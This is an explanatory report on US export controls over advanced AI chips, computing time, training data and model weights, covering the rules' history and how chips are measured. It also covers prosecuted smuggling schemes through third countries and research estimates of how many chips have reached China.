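# How AI chips, training data and model weights cross borders, and how far controls can contain them

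## What moves across borders and what export law covers

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the advanced computer chips used to build artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to limit what companies in China can obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

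An AI developer can import chips, rent computing time on chips that stay abroad, bring in training data, or obtain a finished model as a file. US law covers these unevenly, in part because export control developed around shipments of physical goods.

### Chips, computing time, data and weights

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers. To train the model, the developer repeatedly runs examples from the training data through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips are designed to do huge numbers of these operations at once. Running the finished model takes much less computation. Someone loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips and enters a prompt, and the chips calculate an answer.

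A developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it, but needs training data only to train it. Training produces the weights, which are then used to run the model, so a company that gets hold of good weights can skip training. A customer can rent computing time instead of owning chips, sending data and instructions to a distant data centre and getting back results, which may include a trained model.

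| | Physical form | Can the receiver copy it? | Does the sender still have it afterwards? | Who makes it | What a border officer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors, usually on boards inside servers | No, short of building an advanced chip factory | No | Design firms such as Nvidia, with factories such as Taiwan's TSMC | A crate, its labels and its customs papers, but not the final user |
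| Computing time | Work done by chips in someone else's data centre | No, each hour serves once | The chips yes, the hours sold no | Cloud companies and data-centre operators | Nothing; only network traffic crosses |
| Training data | Files, on drives or sent over a network | Yes | Yes | Publishers, website users, paid annotators, other AI models | A drive in a suitcase, or nothing |
| Model weights | One file or a set of files | Yes | Yes | The developer that ran the training | A drive in a suitcase, or nothing |

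Of these, only the chip is like an ordinary export. A seller who ships one no longer has it, and the buyer cannot copy it. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing power, has 80 billion transistors and is made with a specialised TSMC process, according to *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a datasheet from PNY, which sells the chip. Very few factories can make such chips. Anyone who wants a thousand more of them in China has to get them across a border, and each shipment is another chance to be caught.

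Model weights need to be transferred only once. The recipient can then make unlimited copies, and the original holder, who still has the file, may not know that a copy has left. The same is true of training data, though a developer usually wants more of it later. When a customer buys computing time, there is nothing at the border to inspect or seize, but the owner of the chips can cut off the customer's access. A seller usually cannot stop a customer from using a chip after delivering it.

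US rules on data come from a different department and serve a different purpose. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give "countries of concern" access to sensitive personal data on Americans in bulk, or to data related to the US government. The rule, in effect since 8 April 2025, is meant to protect information about Americans and is not aimed at a Chinese company that carries its own Chinese-language training text to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS wrote a control on model weights in January 2025 and withdrew it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

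### How a licence requirement arises

Most BIS licence requirements apply to items "subject to the EAR", but BIS also requires licences for certain support that Americans give to foreign projects, even when the items involved are outside its rules. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a legal briefing on December 2024 rules, lists four ways an item can be subject to the EAR: it is of US origin, wherever it is now; it is leaving the United States, whatever its origin; it is a foreign product with enough American content (generally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations); or it is what the regulations call a foreign direct product.

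This last category matters most for AI chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law can apply to an item made in a foreign factory, even if it contains no American parts and never passes through an American port. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the item need only be the direct product of US technology or software, or be made with US-designed equipment. Without the rule, BIS would have a far weaker claim over an H100 that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer elsewhere in Asia.

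Most items subject to the EAR can go to most places without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on its classification, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. Destination controls require a licence because of where an item is going, while end-use controls depend on what it is for and can apply anywhere in the world. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that need a licence for items others could buy freely.

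Suppose a company in Taiwan sells a server full of H100s to a buyer in Kazakhstan, one of roughly 40 countries to which BIS extended the destination control in its October 2023 rule.

- The sale is a re-export, meaning that an item subject to the EAR moves from one foreign country to another. It needs a US licence even though neither party is American.
- If the buyer later sells the server to another firm in Kazakhstan, the regulations class the sale as an in-country transfer, and that needs a licence too.
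- If the buyer sends the server on to China, that is a further re-export and a much harder licence to get.

How hard it is to get an export license depends on the policy officials use to review applications. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that under the 2023 rule, applications for a country such as Kazakhstan start from a presumption of approval. Applications for Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, start from a presumption of denial. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Restricted country" here means Macau or any country in the group, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. A third policy, case-by-case review, has no presumption either way.

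A buyer's ownership can override its location. If the buyer in Kazakhstan has an ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) headquartered in Beijing, BIS drops the presumption of approval and reviews the application as it would one from China. The parent test also applies outside the 40 countries, so a Chinese company's branch in Paris needs a licence that a French company there does not.

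The two main types of export control are based on destination and end use. A destination control requires little more than checking the delivery address, which is easy, but it affects every buyer in the country, innocent or not. An end-use control is narrower but requires more work from the seller, who has to find out what the customer intends. Liability depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes having reason to know, so a seller cannot escape liability simply by not asking. Even an honest answer can become outdated after the goods arrive. BIS uses both types. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, adds an end-use control for data centres and destination requirements for five countries.

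The controls on items all apply to moving or transferring a thing. Renting out time on a chip doesn't transfer the chip, and BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale quotes that advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and calls the November 2026 rule a significant policy shift. Until then, companies from restricted countries could use chips in South-East Asia that they could not have bought, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

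### How BIS measures a chip

A licence requirement for "advanced" chips needs a test of what counts as advanced. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation**

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count these as separate operations. The operations per second on a datasheet already include both, so anyone using that figure can leave out the 2 and multiply by bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

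For the H100 in its fastest version, Nvidia gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The asterisk stands for sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero, and which by Nvidia's own account doubles the standard rate. BIS counts the rate without it. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and so:

**989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832**

The same chip does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. TPP includes bit length so that a designer cannot raise or lower it merely by quoting speed at another precision. The version of the H100 that fits an ordinary server slot is slower, at 756.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and has a TPP of 12,104.

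Both far exceed the 2023 thresholds for the main controlled class of chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a chip falls into this class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

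The density test is meant to stop buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by buying many small chips instead of one large one. Eight chips with a TPP of 2,000 have about the computing power of one H100, yet each is well under the 4,800 limit. Under the density test, a 2,000-TPP chip stays out of the main class only if it has more than about 338 square millimetres of silicon (2,000 ÷ 5.92), which makes it more expensive for the computing power it provides. A lower class, with its own limits, covers many of the remaining chips.

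BIS measures a group of chips by its aggregate TPP. Under the EAR, licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip, so 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million. The November 2026 rule applies when a data centre of any size, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. That limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the "about 750" that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from the news site TechCrunch. Analysts often make the same conversion to compare mixed stocks of chips, and give their totals in H100-equivalents.

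TPP measures only a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out how fast the chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Because a chip can't calculate while it waits for data, two chips with equal TPP can differ a good deal in useful work, particularly when running large models. BIS addressed part of this in December 2024 by separately controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

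### The rules since October 2022

The first controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came out on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. The official aim, restated a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to keep China from using such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly through AI models that would help design them. BIS put the rule in place before taking public comments, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

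The main objection to the controls is that American companies lose sales to foreign competitors, which erodes the lead the controls are meant to protect. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024), the US chipmakers' trade body, told BIS that overseas markets make up more than 80% of US semiconductor sales and fund the research that keeps the country ahead. That figure covers all chips, most of them far below the thresholds, so it shows the industry's general dependence on exports but is little help in estimating what these particular rules cost. BIS itself wrote in 2023 that it shared concerns about controls that the United States imposes alone.

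In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules, effective 17 November. It added the density test and dropped an earlier criterion based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. It also widened the destination control from China and Macau to some 40 countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) says this was meant to stop goods reaching China through intermediate countries and firms. The new ultimate-parent test closed the simplest route around the controls, which was to order through a foreign subsidiary. Besides its controls on memory, the December 2024 package extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and added some 140 names to the Entity List.

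The most ambitious measure never operated. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out to manage the spread of large chip clusters and of the most advanced models across the whole world. Its main parts were these:

- a licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, in place of one for a list of countries, with treatment that varied by tier of country;
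- for some countries, an allocation of total TPP;
- exemptions for trusted destinations and for small orders, and a special authorisation for approved data centres;
- a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them.

The rule was meant to give the best American chips and models to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, and to keep them from malicious actors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one.

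The replacement took a year and a half, and the old text stayed in the regulations in the meantime. A copy of the EAR checked in August 2026 still included instructions for licence applicants on counting chips against a country's allocation. Parts of the Diffusion Rule had written earlier BIS guidance into law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

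US policy towards China loosened for a time. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change covers the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, along with less advanced chips, subject to conditions. BIS did not redefine what counts as advanced. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, so exporters still need a licence to send it to China, but they now have a reasonable chance of getting one.

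The rule on remote access came ten months later. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several of the exemptions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster note that one part remains in force, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies to shipments to every country.

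## How chips and servers are smuggled through third countries

The smuggling cases that have reached court mostly begin with an ordinary sale. A case that US prosecutors brought in the autumn of 2026 shows the usual route. Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly ordered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and the United States did not require a licence to export them there. Soon afterwards, an associate of Lui's emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

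### From the manufacturer to the final user

A manufacturer that follows the rules will not sell a controlled server to China without a licence, so the smuggler needs a buyer the manufacturer can accept. That buyer may be a reseller, a data-centre company or a firm that exists only on paper. The buyer declares who will use the server and where. If the declared user is in a country such as Malaysia, the seller can ship without applying to BIS for a licence. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, then re-exports the server to China without a licence. The documents for the first leg look like those for a lawful sale to Malaysia. The plan to send the server on to China makes that leg part of a crime, and the seller may not know about the plan.

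The server may change hands several more times in China before it reaches its user. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese government and military procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including army units, defence universities, shell companies and commercial go-betweens.

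The most systematic account of the route is a study by Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in April 2024. He divides the route into four stages:

- initial procurement, when someone buys the chips from a maker or distributor;
- evasion of customs controls, for example by misdescribing the goods or the recipient;
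- port exit, when a carrier takes the goods out of the port and may divert them;
- transshipment, when the goods pass through an intermediate country on the way to the real destination.

Harithas identifies 11 possible tactics across these stages and concludes that smuggling is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers can combine tactics. For instance, an official who doubts the description of a cargo may still believe the name of the recipient. Harithas reasons from weak points in the supply chain, which shows where chips could be smuggled but gives little idea of how many are.

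His remedies follow the same stages. The US government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved logistics companies, which would have to tell BIS about any consignment that failed to arrive within a set time. These remedies assume that the manufacturer is honest and that the risk is further down the supply chain. In two cases since then, prosecutors have accused people inside the manufacturers.

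### Four prosecutions

Three American cases and one from Taiwan give the most detail about how smuggling works. In one of them, Operation Gatekeeper, a company and its owner have pleaded guilty. The claims below about all other defendants are prosecutors' allegations.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That sum includes attempts, so the chips that arrived may be worth much less. Prosecutors also say that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation.

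Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, face related charges. Gong's associates allegedly obtained chips through straw buyers, who pose as the real purchaser, by claiming that the chips were for customers in the United States or in other countries where no export licence was needed. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly told inspectors hired for the shipments not to mention China.

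The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the charges without naming Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro insiders had a company in South-East Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the user. They say Super Micro sent the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and from there to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

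Prosecutors trace at least $510 million worth of these servers to China, all from about three weeks in April and May 2025. We can't calculate from this figure what share of the $2.5 billion ended up in China, and the Justice Department speaks only of "massive quantities" for the scheme as a whole.

To hide the gap, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones. They displayed some during an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and reused some of those for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man preparing the dummies and moving serial-number stickers. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not claim that it worked.

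Lui's case is simpler, and the charges involve no one inside a manufacturer. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Buyers included the Chinese government, according to an FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Lui's company was also paid indirectly, receiving more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Police arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, about two years after most of the alleged shipments.

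Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, over servers with the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group produced false papers stating that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan. Of these, 74 reached China. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which the group had declared as going to Japan.

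The 74 servers took three routes, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Fifty went through Indonesia. Eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, with help from a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan. The remaining 16 went straight to China, so an intermediate country was useful but not essential, as in Operation Gatekeeper.

Eight of the nine defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery, and prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for four of them. The main US charge against Lui and Liaw carries up to 20 years.

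### What public records show

Outside researchers find much less smuggling than prosecutors, who can get emails, bank records and camera footage. The researchers have to work from what companies and governments publish. The fullest recent study of this kind is by C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, which used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers to describe three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

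| Avenue | What C4ADS found | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | At least 56 restricted chips | $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 |
| Trade through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 |
| Companies with hidden owners | All Nvidia imports by one Singapore firm, Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | 2022 to 2025 |

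The last sum differs from the other two because it covers everything Megaspeed imported. C4ADS does not claim that all of these imports went to China, although Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* treats them as if they did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

That leaves about $15 million of chips that C4ADS connects to China, about 3% of what prosecutors say went there in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", since it counted only chips named in the records. A server in an unmarked box, or one listed in the customs data as computer parts, would not be counted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also allows for undetected smuggling, puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

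The records can also overstate smuggling. One contract in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) is for four A100s, an older Nvidia chip that anyone could export to China until October 2022. A contract from 2025 shows that the chips were sold, but they may have entered the country legally years before. Another example, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a call for bids that had not yet led to a contract.

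Trade data have a similar problem, because Vietnam has chip-testing plants and a chip may pass through the country for an innocent reason. Yet according to Tom's Hardware, some of the more valuable shipments in the C4ADS data listed no weight or freight cost and had a suspiciously round price. One Hong Kong importer received shipments worth $8.7 million on a single day in March 2025, shortly before US controls tightened. That day appears to be included in the $13.4 million total. If so, it accounts for almost two-thirds of the total, and the evidence for a steady flow is weaker than a count of 50 shipments suggests.

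The records show more about how chips are bought inside China. Universities often bought them from regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised, as small items in large contracts covering many products. This makes a single purchase hard for American officials to find, and it puts another seller between the university and whoever brought the chips in.

### Why the checks failed

Smuggling through a third country starts with the buyer's declaration to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can check that the company exists and ask for its address and its plans for the servers, but it relies mostly on the buyer for the answers. In the Super Micro case, the buyer's executives allegedly worked with Super Micro staff to prepare false records for Super Micro's compliance team. In Taiwan, defendants allegedly created fake websites to support the buyer's claims.

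These checks do stop some people. The Justice Department says that in October 2023 a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a Californian supplier for about $170 million, and that 600 of them contained a controlled chip. Prosecutors charged him and two others in March 2026. In messages from the court file, published by Fortune (2026), one of the three tells another to delete every reference to China. Nvidia told The Daily Signal that the men never got past its checks and received no chips from it.

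That is Nvidia's own account, but it fits the pattern of the other cases. The men in the Thai case were outsiders who had to persuade a supplier, while Liaw sat on his company's board. Prosecutors in Taiwan say companies there must visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers, but the person they call the key figure is the Nvidia manager who authorised the release of the chips. Such visits offer little protection if the person who approves the sale is part of the scheme.

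Sellers and resellers also earn money on each sale, which gives them a reason not to check buyers too closely. Two orders give a rough idea of a smuggler's markup, though they may differ in date and equipment. Lui's order comes to about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held eight H100s, the usual number. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, cites a smuggler who handled an order of servers with 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer, worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. On Lui's 27 servers, a gap of $15,000 a chip would be worth more than $3 million.

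Smuggling loses money mainly for people who get caught, though Nvidia has called it "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". CNAS estimates that the profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget.

Customs officers are badly placed to make up for weak checks by the seller. They must pick a few crates out of a huge volume of electronics, and they rely on the shipper's own papers. Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. Malaysian or Indonesian officers have a further difficulty because the shipment breaks an American rule. The 56 servers that Taiwan stopped show that customs checks can work, but by the prosecutors' count more than half of the 130 had already got through.

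The Super Micro case shows two weaknesses in inspections after delivery, which are supposed to catch what earlier checks miss. First, they can happen too late. The company's audit took place in August 2025, about three months after the shipments that prosecutors trace to China, so even a perfect audit could only have discovered that the servers were gone. Second, smugglers can prepare for them. The defendants allegedly prepared the warehouse before the Commerce Department's inspectors came, which would mean they knew of the visit in advance. An inspector learns little from a correct label and a plausible serial number unless someone turns the machine on.

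US rules still require a licence to resell a server once it is in China, but BIS can't search a Chinese warehouse without China's consent, and a reseller who never leaves the country has little to fear from an American court. Chinese policy discourages purchases of American AI chips in favour of domestic ones, but the authorities often ignore the grey market, Tom's Hardware reports. Universities and army units have named restricted Nvidia chips in their procurement records, which suggests they did not expect to be punished for buying them.

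### Whether servers are too large to smuggle

For a long time people openly disagreed about whether AI chips were being smuggled at all. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and on another occasion dismissed the reports as "tall tales", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. One argument for doubting the reports was that AI servers are too large to smuggle. A server with eight H100s weighs more than a hundred kilograms and can't cross a border in someone's luggage.

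The cases give little support to the argument that servers are too big and heavy to smuggle easily. If prosecutors are right, 74 B300 servers left Taiwan for China by three routes. The $510 million in the Super Micro case would cover about a thousand servers even at $500,000 each. In another case, Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. These servers travelled as normal air or sea freight with false papers, so smugglers did not need to hide them. A forwarder can carry a heavy crate as easily as a light one, and a full server is a convenient way to move eight expensive chips at once.

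The size of servers makes a smuggling scheme easier to investigate afterwards, because shipping them requires warehouses, freight forwarders and packing lists, which are the source of much of the evidence in these cases. Size may matter more for Nvidia's newest systems, which link 72 chips in a rack that weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. None of the four cases, as prosecutors describe them, depends on such a rack. Freight companies move much heavier machines every day, so installing and repairing a rack without the supplier's help would probably be harder than transporting it.

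Huang dropped his denial on 3 December 2026, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said, according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. NextShark's *Jensen Huang says for first time Nvidia chips get smuggled to China* (2026) cites an NPR report that he had never said so in public before. Huang maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

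Huang did not claim to have seen the smuggling himself, and prosecutors had already laid out several cases in detail by the time he testified. His testimony matters mainly because the company with the most to lose from stricter controls no longer disputes that smuggling happens. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he also told senators he first suspected diversion "around 2025". The denials date from the same year, so his answer is too vague to show whether he suspected diversion before or after them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him in her opening statement of lying about smuggling to protect sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

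Huang said the supply chain is too complicated for Nvidia to follow. The chips are diverted "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This fits the Lui case fairly well, in which Nvidia sold chips to a server maker, the server maker sold to Lui, and Lui sold to people who shipped to China. It fits the other cases less well, because Liaw co-founded one of Nvidia's direct customers and the accused in Taiwan include an Nvidia manager.

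House members who questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel that week also doubted that distance was the whole problem. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang promised the senators a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to track chips after sale.

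## Estimating how many chips are smuggled into China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, because export papers show only the declared buyer and prosecutors usually learn of a scheme long after the shipments. Most researchers who publish totals add up the known cases, counting each once, and divide by the share of all smuggling they think has been detected. That share is largely a guess, and it affects the total more than any other input.

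### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It compiled two lists from indictments and press investigations, one of chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and one of chips resold inside China. To add up different chip models, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents based on their speed on 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5.

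The diversion list has 12 entries, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, by the end of 2025. Epoch gives this documented total as "nearly 300,000". The cases involving Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singapore company Megaspeed (111,000) account for almost 90% of it. The other cases range from about 10,000 H100s in another Singapore case down to six A100s that reporters traced to a college student.

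Both large entries are open to doubt. For Super Micro, Epoch lists all $2.5 billion worth of servers, though prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China. Epoch cites the indictment's allegation that "most of the servers" ordered by the South-East Asian buyer went to China.

The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia found in an audit. Erich Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia looked for the chips in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but gave no number. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.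 Megaspeed denies smuggling.

If we leave out Megaspeed and count only the $510 million in the Super Micro case, the documented total falls from 282,000 to about 59,000. Epoch says the total is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since some of these chips may never have reached China and other smuggling goes unnoticed.

The same chip can be on both lists, once when it leaves the supply chain and again when someone sells it in China. Five small cases, totaling about 9,000 H100-equivalents, are on both. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China between April and July 2025, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Its reporters repeatedly came across Super Micro servers, so some of the chips they saw for sale may be the ones in the indictment. Epoch can't tell how many, and it leaves the $1 billion out of the diversion total.

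### Guessing what share comes to light

To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch has to assume what share of diverted computing power has been detected. Its central assumption is about 25%. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

We can see how much this matters with a rough version of the calculation. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also discounts the allegations for error, treating about 80% as accurate, which leaves 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total:

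| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the highest total is eight times the lowest. Epoch's full calculation from the diversion list gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can explain most of that range.

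No one has measured the rate for AI chips, and Epoch based its 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in old emails and invoices. This argument is reasonable for company-sized schemes like Super Micro's, but it is weaker for a dealer who sells a few dozen chips and keeps no records.

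The rate also changes as cases emerge. The case against Greg Lui, for example, was not on Epoch's list in April. The servers he allegedly shipped would hold roughly 8,500 H100s if each cost the same as those in his order for Kuala Lumpur. A new case like this should not automatically raise an estimate that allows for undetected smuggling, because the estimate may already include those chips.

### The resale market and the combined estimate

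Epoch made a second estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, which is similar to what reporters had found. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times counted almost 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. For 2025, when there was less reporting, Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200.

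Sales per dealer are even less certain, with estimates ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 chips for the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million in chips in those months. Finally, Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and scales up its estimate to include the rest.

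Epoch produced both estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

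The combined range has a lower limit of 290,000, which is higher than that of either range it comes from. Epoch explains that averaging narrows the range and raises the median. This would be fully justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but the methods rely partly on the same press reports and possibly on the same servers. The lower limit is therefore probably less reliable than it looks, especially if Nvidia really has found Megaspeed's chips.

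Epoch estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. The chips in documented cases alone equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. At the upper limit of 1.6 million, more than half of China's computing power would be smuggled.

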